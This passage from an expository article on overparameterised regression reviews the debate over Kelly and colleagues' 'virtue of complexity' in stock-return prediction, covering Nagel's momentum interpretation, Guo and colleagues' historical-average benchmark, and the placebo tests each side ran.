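| 350 strongest | 4.33 | 4.10 |

Without a penalty, adding 250 fake features to the 100-feature model lowers its risk from infinity to 5.18, which is still worse than predicting zero. Adding 250 weak but relevant features instead lowers it to 4.33. The difference of 0.85 comes from the signal in the relevant features, which stops acting as noise and becomes partly recoverable. With the best penalty, the fake features raise the risk from 3.68 to 4.54. The relevant ones also raise it, to 4.10, because each carries too little signal to offset the error from estimating its coefficient.

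An analyst can run the same check on real data by shuffling each added feature separately across flats. If the model with shuffled features predicts as well as the original, the gain came from shrinkage, and a tuned penalty on the smaller model should match or beat it. Shuffling features separately breaks the correlations among them, so if they are strongly correlated it is better to shuffle whole rows of the added block together.

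## A test on real data: forecasting stock returns

Nobody knows everything that moves the stock market or the form of each effect, so any model of returns is misspecified. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, conclude that such a model should have as many parameters as possible. Their paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, is the best-known applied use of this argument. In a set of slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) still advises "Use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. Other economists have disputed what the experiment behind this advice shows.

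### The theorem

Kelly and colleagues model the return of a single asset over the next month, minus the return on cash. It is a linear function of D features plus noise of variance 1. The analyst observes p of the features for n months and fits a ridge regression. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The true coefficients are random, with mean zero and equal variance, so every feature carries the same share of the signal on average.
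- The features are linear combinations of independent variables, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix have the same distribution whichever share of the features the model includes.
- Included and omitted features are close to uncorrelated overall.
- The ridge penalty is the best one for each p.

Kelly and colleagues evaluate forecasts by R² and the Sharpe ratio. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the model's test error to that of always predicting zero. The Sharpe ratio is a trading strategy's average return divided by its volatility. Each month, the strategy holds an amount of the asset equal to the forecast. The theorem is that, in the limit where n, p and D grow in proportion, both measures rise strictly with p until the model includes all D features.

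Because the shares are equal, this is the random-order case, with κ = p/D. For isotropic features, the theorem's best penalty is the one given earlier for tuned ridge with omitted features. Nakkiran and colleagues had proved a similar result for isotropic normal features and squared error. Kelly and colleagues extend it to correlated features and to the Sharpe ratio.

Their illustration has isotropic features, D = 10n and a total signal of 0.2, so the SNR is 0.2. The limiting formulas give these values, with Sharpe ratios per period:

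| γ | κ | R², min-norm | Sharpe, min-norm | R², tuned ridge | Sharpe, tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | −98% | 0.008 | 0.01% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 10% | minus infinity | 0 | 0.03% | 0.017 |
| 2 | 20% | −95% | 0.017 | 0.05% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 50% | −21% | 0.034 | 0.14% | 0.037 |
| 10 | 100% | −7.6% | 0.050 | 0.27% | 0.052 |

Every min-norm model has a larger squared error than a forecast of zero, as it must when the SNR is below 1, but the strategies still make money on average. A forecast that is much too volatile has a large squared error, but it can still get the direction right slightly more than half the time. For the min-norm fit, the average profit equals the signal it recovers, r²κ/γ. Past the threshold this stays at 0.02, because adding features in random order leaves the total bias unchanged. The Sharpe ratio rises there only because the variance falls.

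With a tuned penalty, adding features helps because less signal is omitted, but the gain is small. A perfect forecast would have an R² of 16.7%, while the full model reaches 0.27%. The theorem also requires some signal. If all the true coefficients are zero, the best penalty is infinite at every p, and the number of features makes no difference.

### Fifteen predictors and 12,000 features

The experiment forecasts the monthly return of a broad index of US stocks. The data run from 1926 to 2020 and include 15 predictors, among them the dividend yield, inflation, the Treasury bill rate and the previous month's market return. Fourteen come from a 2008 study in which Goyal and Welch concluded that such variables would not have helped an investor time the market.

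To vary the size of the model without collecting new data, Kelly and colleagues use random Fourier features. If g is the list of the 15 predictors in some month, they draw a list ω of 15 independent standard normal numbers and compute

sin(2ωᵀg) and cos(2ωᵀg)

Each draw of ω gives two features, so 6,000 draws give 12,000. The features are nonlinear functions of the same 15 numbers, and a linear model with enough of these features can approximate any smooth function of g.

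Each month, they fit the model to the previous 12, 60 or 120 months and forecast the next month. With 12 months and 12,000 features, γ is 1,000. They divide returns by their recent volatility and leave out the intercept. Because the features are random, they repeat the procedure 1,000 times and average the performance measures.

They also report the information ratio, which measures what a strategy adds for someone who already holds the market. They regress the strategy's returns on the market's. Alpha is the part of the average return that the market does not explain, and the information ratio is alpha divided by the volatility of the unexplained returns. By the usual standard, an alpha with a t-statistic above about 2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

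The curves have the predicted shape. At p = n the R² collapses and the coefficients become very large. With almost no penalty, the average return rises nearly in a straight line up to the threshold and is flat after it. The table compares 15 predictors used directly with 12,000 features, all with annual ratios:

| Window | Model | R² | Sharpe | Information ratio (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 predictors, no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 (−1.6) |
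| 12 months | 15 predictors, λ = 1,000 | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 (3.1) |
| 12 months | 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 (2.9) |
| 60 months | 15 predictors, λ = 1,000 | −0.5% | 0.44 | 0.10 (0.9) |
| 60 months | 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.42 | 0.25 (2.3) |
| 120 months | 15 predictors, λ = 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 (1.2) |
| 120 months | 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 (2.2) |

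With 15 predictors and a 12-month window, the small model has γ = 1.25, close to the peak, so its failure without a penalty is weak evidence about small models in general. With a heavy penalty, its Sharpe ratio matches the large model's at 12 months and is higher at 60 and 120. The evidence for the large model is its higher R² in every window, its higher information ratio in the longer windows, and its information ratio of 0.26 (t = 2.5) relative to the penalised small model at 12 months.

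Neither model beats holding the market, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 over a similar period. With an information ratio of 0.31, the best mix of market and strategy would have had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.6, the square root of 0.51² + 0.31².

Kelly and colleagues also find that the strategy cut its holdings before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. The three most important predictors are the previous month's market return, the long-term bond return and the default return (the return on corporate bonds relative to government bonds). They also vary the most within a year. Average returns and information ratios for 1975–2020 are about half those for 1930–1974.

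### The forecast as a weighted average of past returns

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that 12 months of data cannot teach a model anything about slow-moving predictors, and explains what the model does instead. When p is greater than n, the min-norm forecast for a new input x is

xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, with w = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xx

The forecast is therefore a weighted sum of the training answers, and the weights depend only on the features. In the rent example, the predicted rent of a new flat is a weighted sum of the 100 known rents. Training examples with features similar to the new example's generally get larger weights.

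With random Fourier features, the resemblance has a simple limit. As p grows, the inner product between the features of two months approaches, up to a scale factor that cancels,

exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' lists of 15 predictors. Once p is large enough for this approximation to be accurate, further features hardly change the forecast. The model with infinitely many features needs only the similarities between the 12 training months and their similarities to the current month.

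These weights take a simple form when the predictors drift like random walks. Suppose the squared distance between two months is v times the number of months between them, where v measures how volatile the predictors are. The similarity of months k apart is then ρᵏ, with ρ = exp(−2v). Solving the equations gives a weight of ρ to the most recent month and zero to all others, so the forecast is ρ times the latest return. The forecast has the same sign as the latest return, but is smaller when the predictors are more volatile, since ρ is 0.82 at v = 0.1 and 0.37 at v = 0.5.

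Traders call the first part of this behaviour momentum and the second volatility timing. The real model spreads its weights over more months, partly because Kelly and colleagues rescale each feature within the training window. Nagel found that adding 0.69 times the average similarity to each of the 12 similarities reproduces the effect of the rescaling. The weights this formula gives the latest return have a correlation of 0.99 with those from the 12,000 features, and the two sets of forecasts have a correlation of 0.93.

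Nagel then wrote down a rule with no fitted regression at all:

forecast = 0.05 × (1/s²) × (12r₁ + 11r₂ + … + 1r₁₂)/78

Here r₁ is the latest monthly return, r₁₂ is the return 11 months before it, and s² is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the window. He compared three strategies at 12 months and did not rescale the returns being forecast, because this can create a little artificial predictability:

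| Strategy | Information ratio | t |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 features, min-norm | 0.26 | 2.4 |
| Similarity formula | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| Simple momentum rule | 0.39 | 3.7 |

Controlling for the simple rule's returns as well as the market's lowers the information ratio of the 12,000-feature strategy to 0.10 (t = 0.9). Controlling for the similarity formula's returns instead of the simple rule's lowers it to −0.01. Nagel also finds that almost all the gains of the three strategies came before the 1970s, and that the model still acts as a momentum rule when trained on 60 or 120 months of data. The retreat before recessions is also mechanical, because the predictors tend to become volatile around those times, which shrinks the weights.

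He tested whether the model learns momentum from the data by adding an artificial component to the returns that made them tend to reverse. The 12,000-feature model still bet on momentum, and its alpha became negative. The formula implies this result, because the model's weights do not depend on the returns in any sample. With decades of training data, the model could find earlier months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed them, whatever their direction, but with only 12 months, the most similar months are usually the latest ones.

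Nagel's formula holds for all min-norm fits with p > n, but the momentum rule's profit is an empirical finding from the US market, mostly from before the 1970s. Nagel had already raised the issue as the journal's editor, and Kelly and colleagues responded by comparing their strategy with a standard momentum strategy. Their strategy kept a significant alpha, but the benchmark did not account for the predictors' volatility.

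### The historical average

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, propose an even simpler benchmark, the average return over the training window. They start from the possibility that the true coefficients of all the features are zero. In that case the best ridge penalty is infinite, so the best forecast from a model with an unpenalised intercept is the historical average.

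Double descent occurs even when the features carry no signal. There is then no bias, and for isotropic features the variance still falls towards zero past the interpolation threshold. Adding more features therefore brings the error down towards that of the historical average, so the second descent in the R² curve of Kelly and colleagues is not evidence of a signal.

Guo and colleagues fitted the 12,000 features with an intercept, centred the features and averaged the strategy's returns over 100 random draws. These are their results for 12-month windows from 1931 to 2020, with two t-statistics for alpha:

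| Strategy | Sharpe | t, given the market | t, given the market and the historical average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0.43 | 2.7 | |
| 12,000 features, min-norm | 0.45 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 12,000 features, λ = 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 12,000 features, cross-validated λ | 0.43 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

The returns of the three large models have correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 with those of the historical-average strategy. Cross-validation chose the largest available penalty, one billion, in 48% of the months. The historical average had a higher Sharpe ratio than the market before 1975 (0.52 against 0.46) but a much lower one from 1975 on (0.35 against 0.56), when the large models did no better.

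These models have an intercept, which lets them fit the historical average return directly. The model of Kelly and colleagues has none, so Guo and colleagues also ran a version without an intercept. The average rescaled return is 0.16 standard deviations a month (t = 5), and a model without an intercept can fit this average only through its slopes. With uncentred features, this version had Sharpe ratios of 0.40 without a penalty and 0.46 with λ = 1,000. When they centred the features, so that the slopes could no longer replace the intercept, the Sharpe ratios fell to 0.18 and 0.12, and neither alpha was significant.

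The historical average explains the original specification less well (correlation 0.38) than the version with an intercept (0.50). The remaining alphas have t-statistics of 1.9 and 1.8, slightly below the usual standard for significance. Nagel's rule, which includes volatility timing, leaves less unexplained.

The result on centring complicates the misspecification argument. If random features stand in for a missing intercept, adding more of them does shrink a gap in the model, much as extra measurements of a single hidden variable would, but adding an intercept would close the same gap with one parameter. Kelly and colleagues define R² relative to a forecast of zero, so a constant forecast can also have a positive R². A constant forecast of 0.16 would have had an R² of roughly 2%, compared with 0.6% in the original experiment, although no investor knew that number in 1930.

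### The reply and the placebo tests

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that the challenges have little bearing on the theory or the empirical findings. 양 (2025) sets out their answers one by one in the seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity*.

They left out the intercept to keep the model from learning the well-known momentum effect. They say a model with an intercept correlates strongly with momentum strategies. Guo and colleagues would agree, since they found something similar. But Guo and colleagues dispute another claim in the defence, that the average monthly return is close to zero (0.007). This is true of raw returns, but the regression uses rescaled returns, which average 0.16.

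Kelly and Malamud argue that Nagel's rule is not a fair benchmark because it is a distillation of the complex model, and someone who had not studied the model would have had no reason to write down that formula. The objection has some merit, since a rule designed to imitate a strategy will naturally explain much of its return. But it does not apply to the historical average, which investors have long used as a benchmark. It also doesn't explain why an investor should now prefer 12,000 features to the formula.

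The most informative dispute is about placebo predictors. Kelly and Malamud report that the forecasting power disappears when they replace the real predictors with fake ones that have the same persistence and covariances but no relation to returns. Nagel, by contrast, reports that the alpha hardly changed when he randomised the monthly changes of the 15 predictors in a way that removed most of their predictive content but kept their persistence and the dates on which they were volatile.

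Both results can be right if the fake predictors of Kelly and Malamud do not keep the volatile periods on their original dates. The timing of those periods matters for returns. Guo and colleagues tested a rule that ignores past returns and holds more stocks when the predictors have been calm. From 1931 to 2020, the rule had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 and an alpha with a t-statistic of 2.1. Under this interpretation, the predictors contain information about returns, but one number, their recent variance, captures much of it.

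Guo and colleagues ran their own placebo test. For each forecast, they replaced the features with a block of features from a random other period and left the returns unchanged. Over 100 repetitions the Sharpe ratio averaged 0.43, the same as with the real features. But they used the cross-validated model with an intercept, whose forecasts stay close to the historical average whatever the features are. The test therefore shows that the features add nothing to that model, but it provides little evidence about the version without an intercept.

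Another criticism concerns how Kelly and colleagues averaged over their 1,000 random draws. They computed the performance of each draw and then averaged the results. Buncic (2025), discussed by Nagel and by Guo and colleagues, averaged the forecasts first and included an intercept, and the advantage of large models disappeared. Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is in effect a large model. This is a good answer, because an average of 1,000 models with two features each uses 2,000 features, so its success does not show that a two-feature model is enough. Kelly and Malamud add that the averaged small models have much lower information ratios.

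Cartea, Jin and Shi showed, also in 2025, that measurement errors in the predictors can make the Sharpe ratio fall as features are added. Kelly and Malamud consider this a special case of their theory and point out that enough added noise will make any model fail.

### Changing relations, short samples and many factors

The relation between predictors and returns may change over time, and a 12-month window drops old data quickly, which is an advantage the theorem leaves out. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, whose theory adds the change in the coefficients to the risk, uses the same 12-month design with 600 features (γ = 50). It stops there on the grounds that the benefits of complexity vanish beyond γ = 10 in the theory of Kelly and colleagues and beyond about γ = 50 in their data. The theoretical limit is 10 because the model in their illustration contains the whole signal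 at that point. In the data, adding more random functions of the 15 predictors supplies no new information.

A short sample can also make real predictability hard to detect. In the theoretical example above, the best model achieves an R² of 0.27% although the true value is 16.7%. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on true predictability for any forecast that is linear in past returns, and applies it with up to 20,000 random features. If a model fails to beat the historical average with 12 months of data, its features may be useless, or 12 months may be too few to learn their effects. Guo and colleagues do not reject their hypothesis that the coefficients are zero, but this does not show that the hypothesis is true.

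Thousands of individual stocks provide many more observations than a single index. Kelly's slides describe portfolios built from 130 characteristics of US stocks between 1963 and 2021. Each random nonlinear function of the characteristics defines one portfolio, called a factor, and the model combines thousands of factors. Kelly reports that the Sharpe ratio rises with the number of factors, and that the index-timing pattern also appears in foreign stocks, bonds, commodities and currencies. Nagel believes his argument applies at least partly to individual stocks, because a stock's closest match in a short window is often the same stock a few months earlier. But he accepts that a shorter history may be enough if the model smooths across stocks as well as months.

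In recent work on such factor models, basis pursuit gives better portfolios than the min-norm fit once there are enough candidate factors. Basis pursuit is the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and it sets most coefficients to zero. A larger set of candidates then helps because it is more likely to contain the few factors that matter, and the model doesn't need to keep the rest. This supports the idea that small models omit useful factors, but it counts against the assumption that the signal is spread evenly over all features.

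### Separating a smaller gap from shrinkage

More data from the US index will not settle the dispute soon. The t-statistic of an information ratio is roughly the ratio times the square root of the number of years. Over 90 years, a ratio of 0.31 gives a t-statistic of about 2.9. The ratio of 0.10 that remains after Nagel's rule would need about 400 years of data to reach a t-statistic of 2.

The experiment's design can be more informative than its sample size. As with the fake features, the question is whether a small model with a tuned penalty does as well as the large one, and here both models also need an intercept. The original experiment makes this comparison only roughly, with 15 predictors and one heavy penalty, and the results are mixed. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the Sharpe ratio at 12 months, but the large model still has a higher R².

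Adding new predictors would be a better test than adding more functions of the old ones. Once the similarity formula is accurate, 24,000 random Fourier features contain almost nothing that 12,000 do not, so a smaller gap cannot explain a curve that is still rising at that point. Kelly and colleagues advise including all plausible predictors but warn against adding arbitrary ones. The earlier check with shuffled features would also work here if the shuffled features were replaced with placebo predictors that have the same persistence and the same volatile dates as the real ones.

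Such an experiment needs enough data for the model to learn, so panels of individual stocks are more promising than a single index over 12 months. With panels, researchers could also vary the number of observations while keeping the predictors fixed. If the misspecification argument is right, the large model's advantage over a tuned small one should depend on how much signal the small one omits, and it should persist in periods when momentum loses money.
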